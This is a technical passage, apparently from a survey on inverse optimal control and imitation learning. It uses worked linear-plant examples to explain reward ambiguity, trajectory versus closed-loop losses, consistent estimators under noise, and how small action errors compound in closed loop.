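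But a state-only reward suits few controllers, because most limit effort. On a one-dimensional linear plant with constant noise, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch's analysis implies that a state-only quadratic reward can explain only the gain that removes the whole deviation in one step. For the scalar plant that gain is 1.2, so no such reward explains a gain of 0.7. Restricting the reward to the state also hurt imitation in a half-cheetah test with unchanged dynamics, where the state-only version scored 892 and the unrestricted one 1,840.

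Restricting the form of the cost can produce a unique but wrong answer. If an engineer allows only costs of the form qx² + ru², only q/r = 0.56 produces the gain of 0.7. If the demonstrator actually minimises x² + 2.4xu + 2u², this answer fits every recording, but on the plant that grows by 80% a step it predicts a gain of 1.35, whereas the demonstrator would use 1.12. Similarly, *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects one representative of the compatible rewards by least squares and bounds the error in estimating it from finite data. The bounds do not cover any difference between that representative and the demonstrator's true reward.

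Proofs that a reward is identifiable usually assume exact knowledge of the policy. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) give an example where a tiny error in that knowledge can lead to the wrong reward. The true reward is 1 in one of two states and 0 in the other. One demonstrator's actions have no effect on the state, and the other's have almost none, so both choose nearly at random. Together they formally satisfy the condition for determining the reward up to a constant, but the true reward with its sign reversed also fits their behaviour almost perfectly. In a new environment where one action leaves the rewarded state and the other stays there, an agent with the true reward leaves 34% of the time, compared with 64% for an agent with the reversed reward.

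### When the ambiguity is harmless

This ambiguity need not matter if the new controller will work under the conditions in which the old one was recorded, because every compatible cost then gives the right behaviour by definition. Skalse and colleagues treat an ambiguity as acceptable for a given use if all the rewards that fit the data give the same result in that use. They find that most common kinds of data, including demonstrations, are enough to compute an optimal policy in the same environment. Wang and colleagues leave identifiability aside and prove that their method recovers the demonstrator's policy as data accumulates. On a simulated pendulum, their controllers performed better than behaviour cloning in unfamiliar states and when the plant model contained errors, so a cost can be useful even if nobody knows whether it is the true one.

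The reply is correct, but "the same conditions" must include the limits as well as the plant, as the example with three actions shows. The new controller must also stay in states where the recordings are informative, because Skalse and colleagues find that the reward can vary greatly in states that an optimal demonstrator could reach but never visits.

Whether two costs give the same controller also depends on the planner. Over a finite plan, shaping leaves the term γⁿΦ(x(n)), which depends on where the plan ends. An engineer who shapes the cost of each step must therefore subtract Φ from the final cost to keep the same controller. If the planner plans only one step ahead and has no final cost, the three costs for the scalar plant give gains of 0, 0.6 and 0.7. Only the cost shaped by 1.4x² reproduces the demonstrator, although the demonstrator may actually minimise 0.56x² + u².

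Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a reward learned from a single demonstrator can transfer to slightly different dynamics, with a bounded loss of performance, if it explains the demonstrator well enough. Using the cost to find out what the controller is for is more demanding, even if the plant stays the same. The shaped reward for the robot at the junction reproduces its behaviour perfectly, but someone reading it would conclude that the robot's goal is to turn left and that reaching the charger doesn't matter.

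## How a trajectory-matching loss can favour the wrong cost

A wrong cost can even fit the recordings better than the true one. Cao and colleagues show how this happens when the loss compares a planned trajectory with a recording of a controller that was reacting to disturbances. The planner computes the whole trajectory from the starting state, so a later disturbance creates a gap between the plan and the recording. A squared-error loss treats this gap as measurement noise added after an undisturbed run. But the real controller met the disturbance during the run and changed its next action, which changed every later state.

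### A two-step example

Cao and colleagues illustrate the problem with the plant x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k), run for two steps with the total cost

½(θx(0)² + u(0)²) + ½(θx(1)² + u(1)²) + ½x(2)²

Only θ is unknown. The best second action is −½x(1), whatever θ is. The best first action is

u(0) = −g x(0), with g = (2θ + 1)/(2θ + 3)

Suppose the true θ is 1, so g = 0.6, and the demonstrator starts at x(0) = 1. After the first action, a push of 0.1 moves the state from 0.4 to 0.5. The demonstrator sees 0.5 and applies −0.25 instead of the −0.2 it would have planned at the start.

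| | u(0) | x(1) | u(1) | x(2) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | −0.6 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | |
| Plan with θ = 1 | −0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.015 |
| Plan with θ = 0.67 | −0.54 | 0.46 | −0.23 | 0.23 | 0.006 |

A weaker first action would also have left the state closer to 0.5, so the fit accounts for part of the push's effect by making the control weaker. The fitted value, θ ≈ 0.67, cuts the loss by more than half but gives the wrong first action, even though the demonstrator took that action before the push.

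If pushes n₁ and n₂ follow the first and second actions, the best-fitting g differs from the true one by

−(3n₁ + n₂) / (5x(0))

which is −0.06 here. An engineer can avoid this error by matching each action to the state in which the demonstrator took it. The first pair, −0.6 at x = 1, gives g = 0.6 and θ = 1. The second pair, −0.25 at x = 0.5, fits every θ.

A trajectory-matching loss can also favour the wrong cost on the plant x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t). If the demonstrator with gain 0.7 starts at 1 and receives a push of 0.1 after its first action, a two-step recording contains the actions −0.7 and −0.42 and the states 0.6 and 0.3. An LQR rollout without the push matches this recording best when its gain is about 0.65, which corresponds to q ≈ 0.40 instead of the demonstrator's 0.56.

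### When more recordings help

Averaging over many recordings sometimes removes the error. In the two-step example, a push of −0.1 gives θ ≈ 1.44, and fitting a single θ to both recordings gives exactly 1. Cao and colleagues find that, on linear plants, removing the error by averaging requires plenty of data and disturbances that average to zero and do not depend on the state. A steady wind that adds 0.1 in every run gives θ ≈ 0.67, no matter how many runs the engineer records.

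When the plant is nonlinear or a limit is active, disturbances that average zero can still leave a lasting error in the learned cost. Suppose the second action in the example may not exceed 0.2 in size, and pushes of 0.1 and −0.1 are equally common. After a push away from zero, the demonstrator cannot increase its correction, and the state ends at 0.3. After a push towards zero, it ends at 0.15. The average final state is 0.225, while an undisturbed run ends at 0.2. Fitting one plan to all the recordings gives θ ≈ 0.94, and more recordings do not bring it closer to 1. The error is small in this example, but an engineer could not detect it from the loss alone.

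### Comparing responses to the state

Cao and colleagues replace the trajectory loss with a closed-loop loss. For each trial value of θ, the planner supplies a trajectory x(k), u(k) and a gain K(k) that says how the action should change if the state departs from the plan. Writing x̂(k) and û(k) for the recorded state and action, the simpler form of the loss is

L = Σ ‖ (û(k) − u(k)) + K(k)(x̂(k) − x(k)) ‖²

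A term is zero when the recorded action differs from the planned action by exactly the feedback's correction. In the two-step example with θ = 1, the second recorded action differs from the plan by −0.05, and the state differs from it by 0.1. The gain at that step is 0.5, so the term is −0.05 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0. With θ = 0.67, the first step contributes 0.06² = 0.0036, so the wrong value now has the higher loss.

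On a linear plant the planned action is −K(k)x(k), so each term reduces to û(k) + K(k)x̂(k), the difference between the recorded action and the learner's action in the recorded state. The version in Cao and colleagues' algorithm also multiplies each term by a matrix that measures how sharply the cost rises as the action departs from its best value. It requires more computation than the trajectory loss, because its gradient depends on how both the gains and the plan change with θ.

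The new loss assumes that the demonstrator corrected its plan with linear feedback. If the demonstrator was an MPC, Cao and colleagues interpret the result as a time-varying linear feedback that matches the MPC's behaviour.

The closed-loop loss can also favour the wrong cost when the recording contains errors that the demonstrator did not react to. Suppose the demonstrator acts on the correct starting state of 1, but a separate camera records it as 1.1. The action of −0.6 then appears to come from a gain of 0.545, which gives θ = 0.7. These errors need not cancel over many recordings, as the earlier example of planning afresh from noisy states showed. If the demonstrator's own sensor was wrong and the log contains that sensor's readings, the recorded actions still match the recorded states. An engineer using this loss should therefore record the state estimate that the controller used, even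 if another sensor is more accurate.

### Tests in simulation

Cao and colleagues tested both losses on a cart balancing a pole, a quadrotor, a two-link robot arm and a rocket. The learner had to find cost weights and physical parameters such as masses and lengths. In the tests with constraints, it also had to find the limits on states and actions.

Reducing the trajectory loss increased the parameter error on the unconstrained rocket and on the constrained cart-pole, quadrotor and rocket. When the closed-loop loss was reduced instead, the parameter error fell with it and became negligible within tens of iterations, over five starting guesses for each system. Cao and colleagues found that the trajectory loss stayed large during these searches, even when the parameters were almost exactly right. An engineer who chose between the two results by trajectory loss could therefore have rejected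 the correct one.

Controllers built from both sets of parameters then ran 100 times at each noise level, from a new starting state and with random disturbances. The closed-loop method reduced the error between the learner's and the demonstrator's trajectories by at least a factor of ten. Measured by the true cost, its controllers performed about as well on average as controllers built from the true parameters.

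The parameters learned from the trajectory loss could produce a controller that performed poorly even under the cost learned from that loss. On the cart-pole and the quadrotor, the closed-loop method's controller achieved a lower total under that cost than the trajectory-loss controller did. Cao and colleagues explain that the trajectory loss had also produced wrong plant parameters, so its controller minimised the learned cost using an incorrect model of the plant.

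The size of the improvement is uncertain because the two methods used different optimisers. The trajectory-loss searches took 20 steps of gradient descent, while the closed-loop method used the Levenberg–Marquardt algorithm, which usually converges much faster on problems of this kind. Parameter error can also rise early in a search that eventually reaches the right answer. The two-step example can be solved exactly, so it is firmer evidence that the trajectory loss has its minimum at the wrong cost parameters.

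The advantage also shrank as the disturbances grew, and the two methods' ranges of results began to overlap. The feedback gains are calculated around a planned trajectory and may work poorly far from it. Even perfect parameters would not give zero trajectory error in this test, because the disturbances differ between runs of the same controller.

### A test on a real quadrotor

Cao and colleagues also recorded a real quadrotor flying through two gates in a 5 by 5 metre room. A power cable pulled on it, so the controller had to keep correcting. The cost rewarded approaching the centre of each gate at about the right time, and the learner divided a total weight of 1 between the gates. Minimising the trajectory loss produced weights of 0.74 for the first gate and 0.26 for the second, while minimising the closed-loop loss produced 0.45 and 0.55.

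The quadrotor then flew five times with each set of weights in the original setting and in five new ones. The table gives its average closest distance to the centre of the second gate, in metres.

| Setting | Closed-loop loss | Trajectory loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Longer planning horizon | 0.28 | 0.89 |
| First new start | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Second new start | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| New destination | 0.48 | 0.86 |
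| Second gate moved by 0.5 m | 0.63 | 1.14 |

In the new settings, the quadrotor passed through both gates with the closed-loop weights but missed the second gate with the trajectory-loss weights. However, the trajectory-loss weights brought it slightly closer to the centre of the first gate in most settings, and closer to the destination in two.

This test shows that the choice of loss can matter on real hardware, but not that either set of weights is the true one. When the researchers moved the second gate by 0.7 metres instead of 0.5, the quadrotor missed it even with the closed-loop weights and did not get close to the destination. Cao and colleagues conclude that the learned cost applies only to situations close to the one in the recording.

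### Zero loss with too few samples

The closed-loop loss does not remove the ambiguity described in the previous section. If a recording of the two-step example contains only the second step, the recorded action is −½x(1). This action is optimal for every θ, so the closed-loop loss is zero for every θ.

As with residual minimisation, each recorded step gives one equation per action, and a recording needs at least as many equations as there are unknowns. The quadrotor simulation had nine unknowns and four actions, so it needed at least three steps. With only two recorded steps in each simulation, the loss fell rapidly but the parameter error levelled off at a substantial value. The error dropped once the recordings reached about the minimum length.

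An engineer can again check whether the steps are informative enough by computing the rank of a matrix, this time one built from the derivatives of the loss terms with respect to the parameters. Even with enough data, Cao and colleagues' theorem guarantees convergence only to a point where the gradient is zero.

### Estimators that stay consistent under noise

An estimator is consistent if its error approaches zero as the amount of data grows. *Maximum Likelihood Methods for Inverse Learning of Optimal Controllers* (2020) combined the KKT conditions with a statistical model of the noise, but its theoretical analysis covers only linear plants without limits. Rickenbach and colleagues' consistency proof also requires a linear plant.

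In 2025, Wang and colleagues proposed a consistent method for nonlinear plants with random disturbances. Let V(x) be the smallest expected cost from state x, and let E[V(x⁺)] be its average over the possible next states. The method uses the quantity

ψ(x, u) = c(x, u) + γE[V(x⁺)] − V(x)

which is the expected extra cost of taking action u now and acting optimally afterwards. It is zero for the best action and positive for any worse one. On the scalar plant with γ = 1 and no disturbances, ψ is 2.4(u + 0.7x)², the cost that the previous section obtained by shaping with the potential 1.4x².

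The method searches for the cost weights and V together:

minimise the average of ψ over the recorded states and actions

subject to ψ(x, u) ≥ 0 for every state and action, and the integral of ψ over all of them being at least 1

The second condition rules out trivial answers such as all-zero weights. A push changes the next recorded state, but the method evaluates the next action in that state, so the push does not make a good action look bad. The condition ψ ≥ 0 also tests each recorded action against every alternative, whereas the KKT conditions test it only against small changes.

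Wang and colleagues make the problem solvable by approximating V and ψ with polynomials and building ψ from sums of squares, which keeps it nonnegative. The resulting problem is convex, so the search cannot stop at a poor local minimum. They prove that, as the number of recordings and the degree of the polynomials grow, the demonstrator's behaviour becomes optimal for the learned cost. The learned weights converge to the true weights only if the true weights are unique up to scale.

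This method needs exact recordings, but *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems* (Wang, Ringh and Zhang, 2026) extends it to noisy ones. The method uses the data only through averages of quantities such as x², xu and u², which sensor noise changes predictably. If an independent sensor error has mean zero and variance σ², the average of the measured x² is too high by σ², and subtracting σ² corrects it.

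In the earlier residual-minimisation example, a sensor error with standard deviation 0.25 lowered the estimate of q from 0.56 to 0.448. Subtracting 0.25² = 0.0625 from the average of the measured x(1)² restores the estimate to 0.56. This correction is accurate only if the sensor's calibration gives the right standard deviation. If the engineer used 0.2 instead, the estimate would be about 0.51.

For larger problems, Wang and colleagues also use the plant model to predict the averages one step later, which gives a second set of equations for the same unknown averages. They combine the two sets by weighted least squares.

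The two methods rest on the following assumptions:

| | 2025 method | 2026 method |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings | Exact states and actions | Additive noise, independent of the states and actions, with a known distribution |
| Plant | Known, including its disturbances; the distribution of the next state must change smoothly | Known, including any disturbances; may be deterministic |
| Demonstrator | Optimal, with one fixed action for each state | Optimal, with a fixed rule that may choose actions at random |
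| Cost | Weighted sum of known features | Weighted sum of known features |
| Coverage | Starting states cover the whole state space | Recordings miss no state that the demonstrator is likely to visit |

Wang and colleagues tested the 2026 method on a simulated two-state linear plant, using 100 randomly chosen sets of cost weights. Each trial had 256 recordings of ten steps, with noise of standard deviation 0.05 in every state and action. They scaled the weights to a total length of 1, and the errors in the two state weights then averaged less than 0.001, with standard deviations of 0.0065 and 0.0115. The noise was fairly mild, since its variance was about 3% of the starting states' variance.

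These guarantees require more prior knowledge than Cao and colleagues' method, which can learn plant parameters and limits along with the cost. Their method used a single recording in the real quadrotor test. The polynomials also become large quickly. One of degree four in the simulated quadrotor's 13 states and four actions has 5,985 coefficients.

Both methods also assume that the allowed actions are the same in every state, so they do not cover a demonstrator that must restrict its actions near a state limit. For noisy recordings with such limits, *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* discusses a simple adjustment to the KKT conditions that can improve the estimates. However, the adjustment lacks a strong theoretical basis and does not help when noise makes an active limit look inactive.

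## How small action errors grow in closed loop

The damage an action error does depends on how the learner responds afterwards, which an imitation loss does not measure. For example, a demonstrator controls the plant x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) by applying u(t) = −0.3x(t), starting from x(0) = 1, so x shrinks by 10% a step. Two imitators use gains of 0.19 and 0.41 instead of 0.3, and each controller runs for 100 steps.

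| Controller | Gain | Factor applied to the deviation each step | Mean squared action error on the demonstrator's states | State after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.00003 |
| Weaker imitator | 0.19 | 1.01 | 0.0006 | 2.7 and growing |
| Stronger imitator | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.0006 | almost 0 |

Both imitators miss the demonstrator's action by 0.11x, in opposite directions, so their squared errors are equal. But the imitator with a gain of 0.19 is unstable because its gain is below the stability limit of 0.2, while the one with a gain of 0.41 is safely above the limit and remains stable.

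The loss also covers only states that the demonstrator visited. Write f for the imitator's factor in the table and d(t) for the gap between the imitator's state and the demonstrator's. Let e(t) be the imitator's action error in the state the demonstrator visited at step t. Then

d(t+1) = f d(t) + e(t)

The loss is the average of e(t)², so it does not measure how f changes an existing gap d. If f is 0.79, old gaps shrink, and d is at most 1/(1 − 0.79), or about 4.8, times the largest action error. If f is 1.01, a gap keeps growing by 1% a step even after the demonstrator has settled at zero and e(t) has vanished.

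Longer recordings make the loss more misleading here. Over 1,000 steps, the loss falls to 0.00006 for both imitators because the demonstrator's state is near zero for most of that time, but the weaker imitator's state reaches about 21,000. When the same action error is measured on each imitator's own states over the first 100 steps, it is 0.038 for the weaker imitator and 0.0003 for the stronger one.

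A linear fit to exact recordings would find the gain of 0.3, but sensor noise can lead an imitator to 0.19 instead. If the demonstrator acts on the true state but the recorded states contain independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.175, a least-squares estimate of the gain converges to 0.19 as recordings accumulate. Noise of this kind always pulls the estimate towards zero, which is the dangerous direction on this plant.

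### Planning with a wrong model

A controller that minimises a learned cost can fail in the same way. Suppose the learned model is x(t+1) = 0.95x(t) + u(t), in which the uncontrolled deviation shrinks by 5% a step. For the cost 0.0695x² + u², the optimal gain under this model is 0.19. With that gain, the deviation shrinks to 76% of its previous value at each step in the model, but grows by 1% a step on the true plant.

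With the true model, the same cost gives a gain of 0.46, and the deviation shrinks by 26% a step. Any cost of the form q x² + u² with q above 0 gives a gain between 0.367 and 1.2 with this model, which stabilises the plant. Planning with a correct model therefore removes this failure, even if the learned cost is wrong. The model need not be exact, because any assumed growth factor between about 1.105 and 2.2 gives a stabilising gain for every positive q.

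The planner has to include the later costs. With a two-step plan and no final cost, the true model and q = 0.0695 give a gain of only 0.08, which is too weak.

An engineer who compared the two models by imitation loss alone would choose the wrong one. The wrong model can reproduce the demonstrator's gain of 0.3 exactly, with q ≈ 0.177, whereas the true model's gains start at 0.367, so its loss cannot fall below about 0.0002. A loss that also penalises prediction errors, like that of East and colleagues, would expose the mistake.

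### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, gave the standard account of how errors compound. Their bound applies to a task of T steps in which each step costs between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the learner chooses a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over the states in the demonstrator's runs. Then the learner's expected total cost satisfies

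J(π) ≤ J_E + T²ε

where J_E is the demonstrator's expected cost. For policies without randomness, the bound follows from three steps:

1. Start the learner and the demonstrator in the same state, with the same disturbances. They visit the same states until their actions first differ.
2. The probability that they differ at some point in the run is at most the sum of the probabilities for the individual steps, which is Tε.
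3. After they differ, the learner might pay 1 at every step where the demonstrator would have paid nothing, so the extra cost is at most T.

Multiplying Tε by T gives the bound.

A car on a cliff road comes close to this worst case. If it has a 0.1% chance of a steering mistake at each step and one mistake sends it over the edge, it spends on average 4.9 of 100 steps off the road. Over 200 steps the average is 18.8, so doubling the length of the task almost quadruples the time off the road. If the car could recover within one step, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) describes two examples from earlier work that also show quadratic growth, so no general proof can guarantee slower growth than T² without further assumptions.

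They also prove a bound that accounts for recovery. If a single wrong action raises the total cost by at most u when the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards, the learner's extra cost is at most uTε. In the proof, control passes from the demonstrator to the learner one step at a time, and each handover adds at most u times the probability of a wrong action at that step. If the demonstrator can always recover within a few steps, u does not depend on T and the bound grows linearly with T.

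However, ε now has to be the error rate on the states the learner visits, which cannot be measured from the demonstrator's recordings. Measuring it requires running the learner and asking what the demonstrator would have done in those states, which is the basis of the DAgger algorithm discussed later.

Bagnell suggests reading T as an effective horizon, the time over which one mistake can keep affecting the run, rather than as the number of decisions. The demonstrator has a factor of 0.9, so a push loses about two thirds of its effect in ten steps, and the effective horizon is short however long the run is. The imitator, with a factor of 1.01, never recovers from a push.

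### When a longer task does no harm

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that behaviour cloning can avoid the quadratic growth with a different loss, the negative log of the probability that the learner's policy assigns to each recorded action. Summed over a run, this loss is the negative log of the probability of the whole sequence of actions, so minimising it selects the policy under which the complete recordings are most likely.

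This lets them bound the probability of any disagreement during a run directly, instead of adding up an error for each step. A longer task gives the learner more chances to make a mistake, but longer recordings also give a wrong policy more chances to reveal itself. If the demonstrator is deterministic and its policy is among the candidates, the learner's expected total reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most

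8R ln(2M/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here R is the largest possible total reward, M is the number of candidate policies and n is the number of recordings. The length of the task does not appear. With 1,000 candidates, 1,000 recordings and δ = 0.05, the shortfall is at most 8.5% of R, whether a run lasts ten steps or ten thousand.

The horizon can return through the other quantities:

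- If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, R grows with T, and the shortfall grows linearly.
- If the policy has separate parameters for each step, the logarithm of M also grows with T. With a reward at every step the growth is then quadratic again, and no method that uses only recordings can avoid it in general.
- If the demonstrator acts at random, the shortfall generally shrinks with the square root of n instead of n. With a reward at every step, the number of recordings needed can grow quadratically with T.

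Most neural-network policies use the same parameters at every step, so the second problem rarely arises in practice. Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated two-legged walker and an Atari game, scaling the rewards so that the maximum total reward did not increase with the length of the run. The shortfall did not depend on task length for the walker, and it fell slightly in the game as the task became longer.

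This result depends on the choice of loss. Foster and colleagues note that the older analysis loses a factor of T partly because the average error per step, including the average squared error, need not fall as recordings get longer. The new bound also assumes that the demonstrator is one of the candidate policies. Their theory extends to demonstrators outside that set, but they leave a thorough study of that case to later work.

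### Exponential growth with continuous actions

Both analyses measure error by how often the learner's action differs from the demonstrator's. That works for a choice between left and right, but not for a steering angle. An imitator with a gain of 0.3001 acts differently from a demonstrator with a gain of 0.3 in every state except zero, so ε is almost 1 and the quadratic bound is useless.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that better learning does not solve this. For functions of one variable whose slope is at most 1, a learner that sees n exact samples can reduce its average error to about 1/n, but in the worst case its output still differs from the correct value almost everywhere. The bound of Foster and colleagues uses a distance between policies that has the same problem when the demonstrator is deterministic.

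Simchowitz and colleagues prove that small continuous errors can grow exponentially, even if the plant is stable both without control and under the demonstrator. The result concerns what they call simple policies, which have no memory, an average action that varies smoothly with the current state, and randomness, if any, that has the same distribution in every state. An LQR is simple in this sense because it is linear.

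They construct a family of plants and demonstrators in which a learner with n recordings can reach a training error of order εₙ, which shrinks as n grows. For any method that returns a simple policy, some member of the family makes the cost of running that policy at least

constant × min{ 1.05ᴴ εₙ, 1/(ML²) }

where H is the number of steps, L limits how steeply the policy's average action changes with the state, and M limits how sharply it curves. Every 50 extra steps multiply the first term by about 11. More recordings reduce εₙ, but if the error falls in proportion to 1/n, offsetting those 50 steps takes about 11 times as many. The second term is a ceiling on the guaranteed growth.

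### Two plants that need opposite corrections

The proof uses two plants that look the same in the recordings but need different controllers. One of the parameter values that Simchowitz and colleagues allow gives the plants convenient numbers. The state consists of y and z, and the actions are u and v.

Plant A: y(t+1) = 1.4y + 0.6z + u,  z(t+1) = −0.6y + 0.2z + v

Plant B: y(t+1) = −0.9y + 0.6z + u,  z(t+1) = 0.2z + v

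Each plant is stable if left alone. On plant A, a positive y pushes z down, and the term 0.6z then pulls y back. The demonstrators know which plant they control:

Demonstrator A: u = −1.4y − 0.6z,  v = 0.6y

Demonstrator B: u = 0.9y − 0.6z,  v = 0

Under either demonstrator, one step takes y to zero and shrinks z to a fifth of its value. If all the recordings start with y = 0, they have u = −0.6z, v = 0 and the same states in both cases. The recordings therefore contain no information about how to respond to y or which plant produced them.

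A learner that matches these recordings must use u = ky − 0.6z for some number k. The copied term −0.6z cancels the effect of z on y that kept plant A stable. Each step then multiplies y by 1.4 + k on plant A and by k − 0.9 on plant B.

| k | Factor applied to y on plant A | Factor applied to y on plant B |
|---|---|---|
| −1.4 | 0 | −2.3 |
| −0.25 | 1.15 | −1.15 |
| 0 | 1.4 | −0.9 |
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 0 |

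No value of k stabilises both plants. Even with the best k, y grows by 15% a step, so an initial error of 0.001 exceeds 1 after 50 steps. Taking no action would keep either plant stable but would not match the recorded actions.

The demonstrator never leaves an error in y near the target, so the error has to arise elsewhere. Simchowitz and colleagues therefore start half of the runs in a separate region, where the demonstrator's action follows an unknown curved function and brings y exactly to zero. The learner can only approximate this function, so it arrives near the target with a small error in y, where no example shows how to act when y is not zero.

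A test of this used a four-state version of plant A, with slower growth so that the effect was visible over longer runs. Small neural networks learned from 8,192 recordings, and rollout error was measured as how far each rollout strayed along the direction in which the demonstrator keeps the state at zero. As the behaviour-cloning policy trained, its error on held-out recordings fell but its rollout error rose. Over long rollouts, random actions did better than every learned policy because the plant's own stability kept their effects from accumulating.

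The experiment shows that the problem can arise in ordinary training even while the validation loss falls. It does not show how common the problem is, because the researchers designed this plant to be difficult. Foster and colleagues tested a walker that also has continuous actions, and its results did not worsen with longer tasks, so exponential growth is possible but not inevitable.

### How a learner can avoid exponential growth

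A learner that knows the plant can reject every policy that makes it unstable, although searching among the remaining policies may take a lot of computation. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the learner's own closed loop is stable, its cost exceeds the demonstrator's by at most a constant times the total action error on the demonstrator's states. The constant does not depend on the number of steps, but it can be large. In the formula for d(t), for example, a factor of 0.99 means that persistent action errors can produce a state error 100 times their size.

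Recordings that cover more states also help. If some of them included a nonzero y, they would show whether the term is −1.4y or 0.9y, and the learner could copy it. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary behaviour cloning has an error bound that grows only linearly with the number of steps if the demonstrator's states are spread smoothly in every direction, both policies are smooth, and the training error is already small. The demonstrator must also stabilise the plant, though the plant may be unstable without control. A good controller tends not to spread its states this way, because it removes the deviations that a learner would need to see.

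A third possibility is a more complex policy. Suppose a plant follows either x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) or x(t+1) = −1.2x(t) + u(t), and the learner does not know which. Any fixed linear controller leaves one of the two growing by at least 20% a step. But a controller that alternates between u = −1.2x and u = 1.2x brings either plant to zero within two steps, although the state first grows to 2.4 times its size if the first action has the wrong sign. A controller with memory could instead infer the sign from the first response. Simchowitz and colleagues show that suitable randomness or abrupt changes in the policy can also limit the growth. In their experiment, policies that generate random actions with a diffusion model did better than ordinary cloning, as did action chunking, which a later section discusses.

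These tricks do not work in general if the plant is unstable without control. For such plants, Simchowitz and colleagues construct cases in which the error at least doubles at every step until it reaches a ceiling, whatever policy the learner uses. The plant needs enough state variables that the learner cannot try all the possibilities in time, and 43 are sufficient for a run of 100 steps.

### What the result means for IRL

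The exponential bound for simple policies depends on the learner's final policy, not on how the learner found it. It therefore covers IRL as well as behaviour cloning, as long as the learner returns a simple policy, has only the recordings, does not know the plant and cannot interact with it further. Even knowing the true cost would not help the learner, because it still would not know whether it was controlling plant A or plant B.

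The result does not apply to most of the IRL methods described so far, because they either assume a plant model or run the learner during training. Foster and colleagues cite earlier work in which IRL depends less on task length when the learner knows the dynamics or can interact with the plant. This advantage over behaviour cloning comes from the extra information, not from the cost function.

The advantage may disappear if the engineer has to fit the plant model to the same recordings. Near the target, the models of plants A and B predict every recorded state perfectly. A learner that chose the wrong model could have a low imitation loss and no prediction error there, but still produce a controller that makes the real plant unstable.

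### Does receding-horizon IRL grow only linearly?

*Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gao and Hsu, 2022) proves a bound on its IRL method's error that grows linearly with the duration of the task, and contrasts this with the quadratic growth of error in behaviour cloning.

The method learns a cost on states while an MPC runs in a simulator. At each step it samples many short action sequences from the learner's current state and gives low-cost ones more weight. It compares the resulting states with the segments of the demonstrations that begin at the same time, and adjusts the cost to reduce the difference. The simulator must be able to restart from any state the learner visits, so the exponential bound does not apply.

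The theorem concerns the planned action sequences. If their distribution differs from the demonstrator's by less than ε at every step, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, then

D < T √(ε/2)

where D is the total variation distance between the states that the learner and the demonstrator visit, averaged over the run. This distance is the largest difference in the probabilities that two distributions give to any event.

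The proof requires the plans to agree in the learner's own states, where there are no demonstrations. Xu and colleagues therefore assume "one-step recoverability", which means that some policy could bring the learner's distribution of states back close to the demonstrator's in a single step. They argue that this is easy because replanning keeps the two distributions close enough, but the theorem is supposed to establish that closeness. A car that has drifted a metre out of its lane cannot return in one control step, even with a perfect driver. Ross and colleagues had already obtained linear error growth without learning a cost, by assuming that the learner's error is small in its own states and that the demonstrator recovers quickly.

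The bound is also weak for long tasks. D can never exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative once T√(ε/2) reaches 1. For a task of 1,000 steps, the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.000002.

The theorem as stated does not support Xu and colleagues' further claim that the extra total cost also grows linearly with T if the cost of each step is bounded. D compares averages over the run, so the difference in total cost can be T times as large, which gives a bound of T²√(ε/2). An intermediate step in the proof would give a tighter bound, proportional to T^1.5 for a fixed planning horizon, but this still grows faster than linearly.

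The method did perform well in simulation. On a walking robot, its policy achieved 99% of the demonstrator's score without noise and 95% with strong noise in the actions. The strongest competing method, f-IRL, achieved 99% and 78%. On a car-racing task with images as input, the method's policy achieved only 40% without noise, but f-IRL achieved 9%.

On a hopping robot, planning 5 steps ahead gave a score of about 1,100, and planning 20 steps ahead gave about 3,070. Planning 100 steps ahead raised the score only to 3,083 and took more than ten times as many simulator steps to pass 3,000 as planning 20 steps ahead did.

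These experiments do not test the claim of linear growth, because Xu and colleagues kept each task's duration fixed and did not include behaviour cloning in the comparison.

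## Measured gaps between offline error and performance

The theory of error growth shows how far offline error and performance can diverge, but not how far they usually do. To measure the usual gap, researchers compute the errors of many trained controllers on recordings held out of training, then run the controllers and compare their performance with those errors. Most of these experiments tested policies trained by behaviour cloning. Cao and colleagues found a similar gap for learned costs in simulation and on a quadrotor, and in a later trial researchers used a learned cost to run a heat pump in an occupied house for a month.

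### Driving and simulated robot arms

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 networks to predict a steering angle from camera images, then had each one steer a simulated car to a series of destinations. Among the half of the models with the lowest errors, the correlation between squared steering error and success rate in an unfamiliar town had a magnitude of only 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 would be none.

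The correlation rose to 0.54 when the held-out data included moments where the researchers had disturbed the steering, and it reached 0.77 with two extra cameras facing 30 degrees to each side. Both changes test the policy on views from slightly off course, which an expert driver rarely sees.

Two of the models had similar steering errors, but one completed most of its trials and the other crashed in every one, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. A brief large error in a bend hardly changes the average error over hours of driving. In 12 comparisons between training set-ups, the model with the lowest squared error was the best driver only 6 times. The model whose error least often exceeded 10% of the correct steering angle was the best driver 10 times.

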